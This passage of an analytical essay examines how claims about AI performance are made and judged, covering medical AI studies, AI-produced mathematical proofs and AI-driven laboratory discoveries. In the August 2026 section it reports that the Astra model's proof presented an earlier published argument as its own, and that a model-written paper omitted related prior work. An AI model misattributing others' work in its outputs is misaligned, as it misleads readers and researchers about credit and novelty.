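Medical comparisons often have few doctors and artificial conditions. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a review in the medical journal BMJ, examined 81 non-randomised studies that compared AI with clinicians, mostly at reading medical images. The summaries of 61 studies said the AI was at least as good as the clinicians. But the median number of experts in the human group was four. Only nine studies were prospective, meaning they followed new patients instead of reusing old records, and only six tested the AI in a real clinical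 setting. The reviewers judged 58 studies to be at high risk of bias. Only 31 of the 81 studies said further prospective studies were needed.

When a study compares an AI with only four doctors, one who reads images unusually well or badly can change the human average considerably. Researchers who test on old records often leave out blurred images and patients with several conditions, both of which working doctors have to deal with.

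In June 2025, Microsoft described a system called MAI-DxO in a post titled *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*. The test used 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. For each case, the system received a short description of the patient and could ask questions or order tests, each with a price, until it settled on a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case responded to these requests. The most accurate version of MAI-DxO, built on OpenAI's o3 model, diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly. Twenty-one doctors averaged 20% on a subset of the cases, and Microsoft reported that its system was more than four times as accurate.

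The doctors had between 5 and 20 years of experience, but they were generalists, and a generalist would normally send many of these patients to a specialist. They could not use search engines, textbooks or AI, or consult colleagues. Microsoft disclosed this restriction and had a good reason for it, since the journal had published the answers and a search might have found them. But doctors at work can use these resources, so "four times" is a poor estimate of the system's advantage over them. The cases also included no healthy people, so the test could not measure how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold.

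An earlier Google study, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), indicates how much normal resources might help. In it, 20 clinicians listed up to ten possible diagnoses for each of about 300 cases from the same journal. Without help, their lists included the right diagnosis for roughly a third of the cases. With search engines and other standard resources, this rose to 44%. The lists from Google's model alone included it for 59%. Working without resources therefore accounted for part of the gap in that study, but the AI still did better than doctors who could look things up.

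### Trials with real patients

Clinical trials can measure whether a system improves care, and their results are mixed. One of the most favourable, the MASAI trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two procedures. In the usual procedure, two radiologists examined each X-ray. In the other, an AI system estimated the risk, and one radiologist examined most of the low-risk X-rays while two examined the high-risk ones. The final results, published in The Lancet in January 2026, showed that the AI-supported procedure detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual one, with no increase in false alarms. It also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The trial compared radiologists with and without AI, so it is not evidence that the AI could do the job by itself.

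*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits to 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health. Some clinicians had a tool, built on an OpenAI language model, that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how they said they felt afterwards, and fewer errors in the records are only indirect evidence of better health. OpenAI helped to run the study.

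The TRICORDER trial in Britain gave 96 general practices a stethoscope that uses AI to detect heart disease and compared them with 109 practices that did not get one. Practices with the stethoscope did not diagnose significantly more heart failure overall. Patients whom doctors examined with it were about twice as likely to receive that diagnosis, but many practices rarely used it or stopped using it. Doctors may also have chosen it for patients they already suspected of having heart disease, so the higher diagnosis rate among examined patients is weaker evidence than the overall result.

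A system can also do well alone but poorly when people use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public invented medical situations. The language models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they received the full description. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used their usual sources. Users often left out important details or did not follow good suggestions. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But a test that supplies all the facts doesn't measure whether a system can get them from a patient, which is part of a doctor's job.

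### Baselines that flatter people

Human baselines can also overstate how well people usually perform. A researcher who recruits volunteers, gives them a quiet room and averages their answers may get better work than the public usually receives. Bar exam candidates have studied for months, and many practising lawyers would struggle to pass the exam without studying again.

Ordinary professional work is often hurried and inconsistent. *Time of Day and the Decision to Prescribe Antibiotics* (Linder, Doctor and colleagues, 2014) covered more than 21,000 visits to American doctors for coughs, colds and similar infections. The odds that a doctor prescribed antibiotics were 26% higher in the fourth hour of a session than in the first, probably because the doctors were getting tired. In the Swedish screening trial, two radiologists working in the usual way missed about a quarter of the cancers.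 Hassan and colleagues found that the original contest's human translation scored only 62.1 on a scale where Microsoft's system scored 69.0, and they had seen supposed translators hand in lightly edited machine output.

This is a fair reply to anyone who compares a machine with an ideal expert. A hospital deciding whether to buy a system needs to know how its own staff perform on a busy afternoon. But the system must then be tested under the same conditions, with incomplete notes, poor images and patients who forget to mention their medicines. Comparing the machine at its best with people at their worst is as unfair as comparing it with an ideal expert.

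### When a restricted comparison is useful

Researchers can have good reasons to restrict the experts they compare with a model. If they want to know whether a model can work out a diagnosis from the facts, letting doctors search for a published answer would spoil the test. A fixed baseline can also help track progress, even if it is low. If one system scores 30% and its successor scores 85% on the same cases, the successor has improved on the first, whatever the doctors scored.

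A machine that loses to people who had no books and little time would very probably also lose to them under normal conditions. But if it wins, the restrictions might explain the win, so the researchers need to estimate how much the missing resources would have helped. Google's study did this by testing the clinicians both with and without those resources.

Some restricted conditions also resemble real ones. A nurse in a remote clinic may have no specialist to call, and most people who paste a foreign news article into a translation program would never have hired a translator. For them, it is more useful to compare the AI system with what they might have done without it, such as guessing.

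## Whether mathematical results are correct, new and important

If a mathematical proof is valid, the theorem is true, regardless of who found the proof or how much help they had. But someone who says that "AI solved an open problem" is making four claims, and a valid proof establishes only the first, that the result is correct.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The proof is correct | Specialists have read it, or a computer has checked a formal version of it |
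| The result is new | A thorough literature search, and questions to people who work on the problem |
| It answers the question experts care about | What experts said about the problem beforehand, compared with the exact theorem |
| The AI did the work | The prompts, the human guidance, the material the AI could read, and the other problems it attempted |

Specialists can take months to read a difficult proof. They increasingly rely on *Lean*, a language for writing theorems and proofs in enough detail that a computer can check that each line follows from earlier ones. Readers no longer have to trust the author's reasoning, but somebody still has to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean matches the one announced. Lean cannot settle the other three claims.

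Over a year, OpenAI's evidence that its results were correct became much stronger, while mathematicians continued to argue about whether the results were new, how important they were, and who deserved credit.

### Ten Erdős problems in October 2025

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, some with cash prizes. The British mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved. eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) traces how people at OpenAI described their GPT-5 model's work on these problems.

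| Author of the post | Wording | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Sébastien Bubeck, October 12 | GPT-5 "just 'solved'" problem 339 "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago" | The model found an old paper |
| Mark Sellke, later | It had identified ten problems "listed as open" | Unclear, unless the reader knows what "open" means on Bloom's site |
| Kevin Weil, after Sellke | It "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" | The model produced ten new proofs |

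Bubeck's post was accurate, and the quotation marks around "solved" made clear that he was joking. Sellke's phrase was also accurate, because it described how the website listed the problems. Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then stated outright what some of Sellke's readers might have inferred, and added that the problems had "all been open for decades".

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" means only that he has not seen a paper that solves the problem. He wrote that GPT-5 "found references, which solved these problems, that I personally was unaware of". The Decoder reported that most of the posts were soon deleted and that the researchers admitted their mistake. It also criticised Bubeck, who knew what the model had contributed, for using the ambiguous phrase "found solutions", which can mean either finding existing solutions in the literature or working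 out new ones.

The claim was wrong about whether the results were new and who had done the work, so nobody had to dispute the proofs. A message to Bloom before posting would have prevented the error. The error also drew attention away from a useful result, since the model had found papers that the person who maintains the list had missed. Terence Tao, a prominent mathematician at UCLA, thought at the time that AI was most useful to mathematicians for chores such as searching the literature, and less useful for solving the hardest problems, but that view was out of date within a year.

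### The unit distance conjecture

OpenAI prepared its next major claim about an Erdős problem more carefully. OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture from 1946. It published the proof, an abridged record of the model's working and a companion paper by nine outside mathematicians, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues). Sellke and a colleague at OpenAI had asked Daniel Litt, one of the nine, to check the proof.

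The problem is to place *n* points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. A straight row gives *n* − 1 such pairs and a square grid about 2*n*. Erdős found a way to scale a grid that gives about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that it must do so for every arrangement. OpenAI's model disproved this by showing that, for infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement has at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, another of the nine, showed that δ can be 0.014. With that value, *n*^δ reaches 2 only at about 3 × 10^21 points, so the discovery concerns what is possible in principle.

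Erdős's grid can be described as the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Mathematicians know many richer number systems of this kind. Sawin explains that the obvious approach of choosing one system and taking more and more points from it is discouraging, because the calculation gives Erdős's bound again whichever system one chooses. The model instead used an infinite sequence of ever larger number systems while keeping the relevant primes small. Theorems from the 1960s guarantee that suitable sequences exist.

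Noga Alon and colleagues confirmed that the proof was correct and published their own shorter proof. Litt wrote that it did not take him long to be convinced. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, said he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation". Alon called the solution "an outstanding achievement".

Good evidence that the problem was important also existed before the result. Erdős had offered $500 for a proof or disproof. On April 16, about a month before OpenAI's announcement, Bloom put the problem on a list of the top ten Erdős problems. Bloom wrote the list because some people had concluded from earlier AI solutions that all of Erdős's problems were trivial.

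The nine were more cautious about what the result meant. Bloom asked whether it had taught mathematicians something new about geometry and answered with "a moderated yes". The result showed that number theory had more to contribute than people had suspected, but it provided none of the powerful geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have required. OpenAI's announcement quoted the "moderated yes" and left out Bloom's remark that some specialists might be "a little disappointed", though it linked to the whole paper.

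Gowers misheard the news and spent an evening believing that the model had proved the conjecture. He found it "a big relief" to learn that the model had found a counterexample, because a computer might find one by trying many things and getting lucky. Gowers tried to make this intuition more precise by asking how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct a proof. If the hints take *k* binary digits and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2^*k* + *t*, since an expert without hints could try all 2^*k* possibilities. The hints here might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the best known construction, and to use larger and larger number systems with small primes. Gowers guessed that this was a fairly short list for such a famous problem, but bet that AI would soon solve problems that nobody could explain away like this.

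Melanie Matchett Wood thought that a group with the right expertise would have found the counterexample if it had put as much effort into looking for one as the nine put into studying the model's proof. But she saw no reason why anyone would have assembled such a group, so even on her view the model deserves some credit. Whether such a group would have succeeded is hard to test. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number systems and failed, and he warned that it is "always tempting" to call a finished proof obvious.

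Wood's other two qualifications are more serious. First, the model's paper did not properly cite closely related earlier ideas. A human author could say that they had not known about them, but a language model has in some sense read them all. Second, the announcement "does not show us all the times AI has claimed to have a proof" and been wrong. OpenAI said that it had tested the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but its post did not give the size of the collection. Readers could not tell how many other problems the models had failed to solve, although OpenAI did publish how often they solved the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing.

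OpenAI also described the solution as autonomous, and there is good evidence for this. According to the nine, the model produced the mathematics "in one shot", and people then worked with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to improve the explanation. Arul Shankar read the record of the model's working and noticed that the model had spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, which went against the prevailing opinion.

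### Ten more results in August 2026

At the start of August, OpenAI released ten results from GPT-6 Astra, which it was still testing. Each solved or advanced a long-standing problem, and OpenAI said the computing cost $2,000 in total. That would be less impressive if it excluded failed attempts. Joseph Howlett, a journalist at Scientific American, describes the reaction in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

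One result improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can be packed in spaces with very many dimensions. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said that the proof depended on an argument he and a collaborator had published in 2016, and that Astra had presented this argument as its own. Another result answered an old question about *groups*, the structures mathematicians use to study symmetry, by showing that at least one group cannot be faithfully approximated by simpler ones in a particular way. The key step combined ideas from 2016 and 2019 papers that Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology co-wrote.

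OpenAI said in its press release that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Most readers would conclude that the subjects had been stuck before Astra, but Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, argued that the recent papers showed otherwise. Someone might still defend the sentence as literally true if those papers had supplied only methods. OpenAI later changed the wording.

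The critics disagreed about how serious the fault was. Miller said that OpenAI was ignoring other people's work "in a deliberate way" and that this pointed to research misconduct. Fournier-Facio thought the company's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper, and blamed a publicity department that wanted to sound impressive. Howlett's headline reflects the harsher view. The facts in the article show that Astra relied on earlier ideas and that OpenAI's first description was misleading, but they do not establish intent.

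The theorems are still new even though their proofs use some existing methods, since mathematicians routinely build new results from old methods. Thom called the argument about groups "creative and at the same time elementary". Only some of the ingredients were already in print in August 2026, whereas in October 2025 the solutions themselves had been published.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had solved the problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for a solution.

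The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, the main equation is

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* + ∇*p* = νΔ*u* + *f*

Here *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* the pressure, ν the viscosity (internal friction), and *f* any force from outside. The first two terms give the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. Viscosity tends to smooth the motion. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning that its speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so the equations would stop describing reality at a blowup.

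The official problem asks for a proof of any one of four statements, which Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* sets out in Lean.

| Statement | Space | Outside force | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unbounded | None | Every smooth flow stays smooth forever |
| B | Repeating pattern | None | Every smooth flow stays smooth forever |
| C | Unbounded | Smooth force allowed | With some starting flow and force, no smooth solution lasts forever |
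| D | Repeating pattern | Smooth force allowed | With some starting flow and force, no smooth solution lasts forever |

A and C could both be true, because a blowup that needs a smooth force would prove C but leave A open. A blowup without any force would also prove C, since a force of zero counts as smooth.

OpenAI's system proved C and D. In its solution, a fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex forms, spirals inward and grows long and thin while it spins faster and faster. The fluid's speed becomes infinite at a single point, although its total energy stays finite.

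Proving that a fluid can blow up is easy if the force on it can be anything. One can write down a flow that speeds up without limit, put it into the equation and define the force as whatever is left over. Normally that force becomes infinite too. The difficulty is to choose a flow whose enormous terms cancel. As a simple illustration, 1/(1 − *t*)² + sin *t* and −1/(1 − *t*)² both grow without limit as *t* approaches 1, but their sum is just sin *t*. OpenAI's system found a flow whose terms cancel in a similar way throughout the fluid, so the force stays smooth up to and through the moment of blowup. People must read the formal statement of the theorem, because if it omitted the word "smooth", Lean would accept a far easier proof.

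OpenAI published the proof with a Lean version and said it did not intend to claim the prize. The proof is correct and settles the problem as the Clay Institute posed it.

### Whether it was the right problem

Two weeks later, Howlett asked in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* whether this was the question experts cared about. "The most important problem is unsolved," said Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago. Silvestre agreed that OpenAI had settled the Clay problem, but most specialists wanted to know whether a fluid could blow up through its own motion, without a carefully designed push.

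Diego Córdoba, who had spent several years studying blowups with forces, defended the version OpenAI had solved. "All fluids we know of are under some kind of external force," he said. This is a good reason to include a force, but it does not answer Silvestre's point that the version with a force is not the problem experts wanted to solve. Howlett also describes OpenAI's force as contrived and unlike anything in the real world. Ordinary gravity, for example, would not have the same effect, because uniform gravity only changes the pressure in a fluid of constant density that fills all of space.

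A few days before Howlett's article, the mathematicians Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) gave the objection mathematical support in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*. They studied flows with two features of OpenAI's solution. First, the part of the flow that is symmetric around the central axis speeds up no faster than certain rates, which differ along and across the axis. Second, the flow is perfectly symmetric in a small region at the centre, which may shrink as the blowup approaches.

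They then considered a force that is *real analytic*, meaning that its values in one small region determine it everywhere. A force of zero is analytic, but OpenAI's is not, since it is exactly zero far from the vortex and nonzero near it. With an analytic force, the perfect symmetry at the centre has to extend through the surrounding fluid. Constantin and colleagues proved that a symmetric flow with these speed limits cannot blow up. So nobody can remove the force from OpenAI's solution and keep both the symmetry at the centre and the speed limits.

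Howlett summarised this as proof that OpenAI's method could never be extended to the full problem "barring some completely new idea". The theorem is a little narrower, because it applies only to flows with both features. Constantin and colleagues wrote that they had not checked OpenAI's proof and had relied only on its description of the flow.

OpenAI's theorem left open the question that Silvestre considered more important, but a proof followed within about ten weeks. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a proof, with a Lean version, that the equations can blow up without any force. They relied heavily on AI. According to Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, they followed an approach that experts had expected to work. They computed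 an approximate flow that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

The forced result had been useful to mathematicians in the meantime, even though it did not answer the question most experts had in mind. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, rewrote half of the proof in a more readable form, called OpenAI's work "a major advance" and claimed no original contribution. In November they simplified the proof in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026). *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) uses OpenAI's theorem to study whether forces that cause a breakdown can be found arbitrarily close to any given smooth force. The answer depends on how one measures closeness.

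### Who solved it

Quanta Magazine's headline, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), credits AI, while the magazine's summary of the article credits "Mathematicians at OpenAI". The details OpenAI disclosed show why it is difficult to choose between the two.

OpenAI had heard rumours on September 1 that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems. It set a new model, more capable than Astra, to work on all the open ones and a few others. It gave A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. One of the easier problems was the same blowup question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. After nearly 100 agents solved the version without a force in about 50 hours, OpenAI decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. Staff moved agents from the other Clay problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the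 Euler solution, and used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups.

The group that succeeded ran about 10,000 agents at once and found the solution 88 hours after the first agents started. If 10,000 agents had run for that whole time, they would have done about 100 years of work. OpenAI reported that the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (fragments of text) on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems together. After the solution was found, Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay signed "A worried Belgian researcher", quotes a BBC headline that mentioned the 88 hours.

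This is a much fuller account than OpenAI gave in May. Readers know that the company tried the other open Clay problems and announced a solution to only one. They can't treat the rest as ordinary failures, because OpenAI withdrew agents from them partway through. The account also explains who did what. The agents produced the proof, and people chose the targets, moved resources and steered the agents towards promising ideas. OpenAI had called the May result autonomous, but it did not describe this one that way.

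The dispute over credit concerned the rumour. On September 7, the day before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that the Euler equations can blow up with a smooth force. They used AI heavily and built on work by Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tao (2026) called the proof "a remarkable achievement" and regretted that outside events had forced them to publish before the papers were ready. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI took on the Navier–Stokes problem after learning that the pair were using a particular method on a related problem.

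Buckmaster had reasonable grounds for suspicion. Martínez-Zoroa told Howlett that most other groups were studying blowup without a force, so it was striking that OpenAI succeeded with a force within days of hearing about the pair's progress. But Buckmaster said that he did not know whether the company had used their data, and that he was not accusing anyone.

OpenAI accepts that the rumour prompted its effort, but says that it learned only later what Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved, and that neither its staff nor its agents saw their work before publication. Versions C and D of the official problem mention forces, so a team that tried every version would have come across that route without a tip. The proofs also differ. Alpöge and Buckmaster's method repeatedly adds small, rapid waves to a flow, and the existing flow amplifies each new layer. OpenAI's solution is built around a single collapsing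 vortex, and its Euler result involves no force.

Alpöge and Buckmaster had used OpenAI's products in their research, and the company "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from this use helped improve its models, although it considers this unlikely. Outsiders would need access to the training data to check. OpenAI acknowledged that the pair had solved the forced Euler problem first. But its manuscript names only "OpenAI" as author, and the Belgian essay objects that readers therefore cannot tell which ideas came from staff, from agents or from earlier work.

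### The Riemann hypothesis and the purpose of a proof

Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day that he and Buckmaster released their unforced Navier–Stokes proof. He had produced the Riemann proof with an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude. The conjecture dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. It implies that the number of primes below *x* never differs from a standard estimate by much more than the square root of *x*. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis, which is a similar statement about primes in regular sequences, such as the primes that end in 7.

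The evidence that the proof is correct is as strong as mathematics can offer. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Nobody doubts that the result is new, or that it is the one experts wanted. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

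At first, though, hardly anyone could say why the theorem was true. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no version for human readers. Tao ranked this result as the least "digested" of Alpöge's three new ones. A first look suggested that the proof used some of the most advanced tools in number theory, and he expected that understanding it would take time.

Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists had warned about this kind of result in September, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. In their view, solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

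The medalists' argument is about construct validity. Solving a famous problem used to be a good test of understanding because people had to develop new ideas and explain them before anyone would believe the solution. When a machine can produce a proof and Lean can certify it, a solution no longer guarantees that anybody has learned the ideas. The argument is consistent with the claim that AI solved the problem, but it counts against the inference that mathematics has gained as much as it would have from a human proof.

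Such a proof still has value. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and all of them now hold without that assumption. An explanation can also come later. Nine people reduced the unit distance proof to a few pages, and Lei and Ren did similar work for Navier–Stokes. Michael Rubinstein records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that a 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof appeared on November 25. It is about 220 times shorter than the original but still far too long for most mathematicians to read.

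## Claims of discovery in laboratory science

A claim about an enzyme or a crystal needs physical experiments, and each usually answers only part of the question. Laboratory science has no equivalent of Lean, which lets a computer check a finished proof. In *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) warn that AI can now generate hypotheses far faster than older methods, and that this may hinder science unless researchers find reliable ways to check those hypotheses at the same scale.

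The word "discovery" can refer to finding a *candidate*, confirming an *effect*, or explaining its *mechanism*. A candidate is something that data or a calculation suggests may exist or have a certain effect. An effect is confirmed when scientists observe it in an experiment, and its mechanism is how it comes about. These achievements can be decades apart. Doctors had used aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it reduces inflammation.

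### Google DeepMind's crystals

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that it had discovered millions of new materials with a program called GNoME. The program proposed 2.2 million new crystals, solids whose atoms form a repeating pattern. It altered known crystals, for example by swapping one element for a similar one, and used a neural network to estimate the energy of each result. DeepMind then checked the promising ones with a slower calculation based on quantum mechanics.

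A crystal tends to be stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other compounds. DeepMind counted a proposed crystal as stable when its energy per atom was no higher than that of any mixture of other compounds with the same proportions of elements. All 2.2 million crystals in the headline figure passed this test against previously known compounds, but only about 380,000 passed when DeepMind also compared the new crystals with each other. The headline figure therefore included some 1.8 million crystals that DeepMind's own final calculation did not class as stable.

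The remaining 380,000 were only candidates. The calculation describes a perfect crystal at absolute zero and does not show how to make it. It can also rule out materials that exist, such as diamond, which is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure.

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined a sample of the list in 2024. They found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Some contained scarce radioactive elements and so are unlikely to have a practical use. The two chemists also objected to the word "materials" because they think it implies that a substance has a use. DeepMind stood by its paper.

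A robot laboratory at Berkeley tried to make 58 compounds that calculations, including DeepMind's, had identified as promising. It reported success with 41 of them in seventeen days, according to Raymond Uzwyshyn, who writes about AI and research. Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. In the predictions, each element had its own position in the crystal, but in real crystals similar elements often share positions. Once the chemists allowed for this, many of the products appeared to be known compounds. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley work, defended it as a test of what a laboratory could do without people, but accepted that a human expert could analyse the samples better.

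Uzwyshyn thinks the dispute showed the project "working as it should", because other scientists' doubts are part of how a prediction becomes knowledge. This is a good defence of the research, but not of an announcement that used the word "discovered" before the doubters had seen the data.

By the time the GNoME paper appeared, according to DeepMind, other laboratories had independently made 736 of the 380,000 crystals that GNoME had predicted would be stable. This is the best evidence for the predictions, and it shows that some of them were right. But the 736 are about one in 500 of the total, and they are not a random sample, because chemists chose what to make for their own reasons. Nobody appears to have published a later count, and most of the predictions have been neither confirmed nor refuted.

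### A pattern beside a known enzyme

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic introduced a biology laboratory it had set up that year and announced the laboratory's first result. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) states that Claude "autonomously discovered a novel enzyme system" with "a pattern reminiscent of CRISPR".

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) describes a search for new systems built around *reverse transcriptases*, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, the reverse of what cells normally do. Anthropic gave its agents one written brief and a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. Over 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, they collected about 200,000 clusters of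 the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of proteins that might work alongside them, and sent 19 reports to Anthropic's scientists.

One of these reports came from a side investigation. An agent reading the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The enzyme was already known from very large viruses that infect bacteria. Next to its gene were a partner gene of unknown function and between 3 and 21 copies of a unit about 200 DNA letters long. Anthropic named the combination array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART.

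It was useful for a machine to detect this. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), the technical report behind the announcement, explains that ordinary search software sorts sequences by features that researchers specified in advance. Such software can miss an anomaly that nobody thought to specify, and human experts cannot read billions of sequences to look for one.

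The comparison with CRISPR made the result sound more important. CRISPR is a defence system in bacteria. Its array of repeats stores fragments of DNA from past viruses, and the cell copies these into short RNAs that guide a cutting protein to matching DNA. Scientists can replace the guide to choose where the protein cuts, which is why CRISPR became a gene-editing tool. ART also has an array beside an enzyme gene, and Anthropic's scientists found in the laboratory that the array produces distinct short RNAs. But ART has none of the *cas* genes that CRISPR systems carry nearby, and nobody had shown that its RNAs guide anything.

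Anthropic acknowledged the main gap, writing of ART that "we don't yet know its function". It also wrote that ART's features had appeared together in only a handful of other systems, "all of which are programmable". Both statements can be true, but the second suggests that ART is probably programmable too. The post's opening examples, which all began as oddities in nature, encourage the same inference: the enzymes that made gene splicing possible, the heat-resistant enzyme behind the standard method of copying DNA, and CRISPR. To judge that inference, readers would also need to know how many such oddities never proved useful.

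MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) describes a widely shared post in which Lucas Harrington, a biologist and co-founder of the gene-editing company Mammoth Biosciences, objected that finding a cluster of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed.

The history of CRISPR supports Harrington. Researchers in Japan noticed its repeats in 1987, but only in 2007 did an experiment show that the system protects bacteria from viruses, and only in 2012 did scientists show how to direct its cutting protein to a chosen sequence. Still, an easy step can be worth automating if there are billions of sequences to inspect. The objection is a reason not to treat the pattern as a tool or a finished discovery, but it is not a reason to dismiss the search that found it.

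Within two months, *Anyone, Anywhere Can Be An Experimental Biochemist* (2026), a post by the computational biologist Keith Robison on the blog Omics! Omics!, reported that Ginkgo Cloud Lab had made several of the enzymes and found that they work as reverse transcriptases. The experiment cost $14,000 at catalogue prices. Robison works for Ginkgo, which sells the service, so the post is partly an advertisement.

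| Question about ART | Anthropic's evidence in September | Ginkgo's evidence in November |
|---|---|---|
| Does the array produce RNA? | Yes, a set of distinct short RNAs | None |
| Can the enzyme copy RNA into DNA? | None | Yes, for several versions in the laboratory |
| Does the enzyme act on its own array's RNA? | None | Apparently, in the laboratory |
| What does the system do for the virus? | None | None |
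| Can scientists program it to edit DNA? | None | None |

ART now has confirmed effects, but no known mechanism or use. Ginkgo's result was also the least surprising one on the list, because the enzymes' sequences had already marked them as reverse transcriptases. Finding out what the short RNAs do in an infected cell will probably be harder. They are abundant, though, making up as much as 8% of one virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, in data that other researchers had published.

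Robison did not join the critics who faulted Anthropic for announcing a result without this experiment. Many of his own papers were purely computational, and his first contained more than 400 observations, too many for anyone to test easily. Biologists publish candidates, and Yoon and colleagues call theirs a candidate in places. The announcement's title, in which Claude "discovers" a system, omits that qualification.

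### Who noticed the repeats first

Anthropic's word "autonomously" fits the search better than the research as a whole. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares the company's accounts. In its post, Anthropic wrote that its scientists' involvement was limited to "the initial prompt and the lab work". According to the technical report, "the authors directed the analysis" in a later phase, while Claude wrote and ran the code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more careful, saying that Claude had "mostly, though not entirely" found the system.

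The word "novel" caused more trouble. Anthropic wrote that Claude "appears to be the first" to notice the array and the partner gene. Manney (2026) drew the natural conclusion in the title of an article for the website PJ Media, *An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed*.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told The New York Times that his team had already studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published its findings. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, told the newspaper, "Many of us know about these systems."

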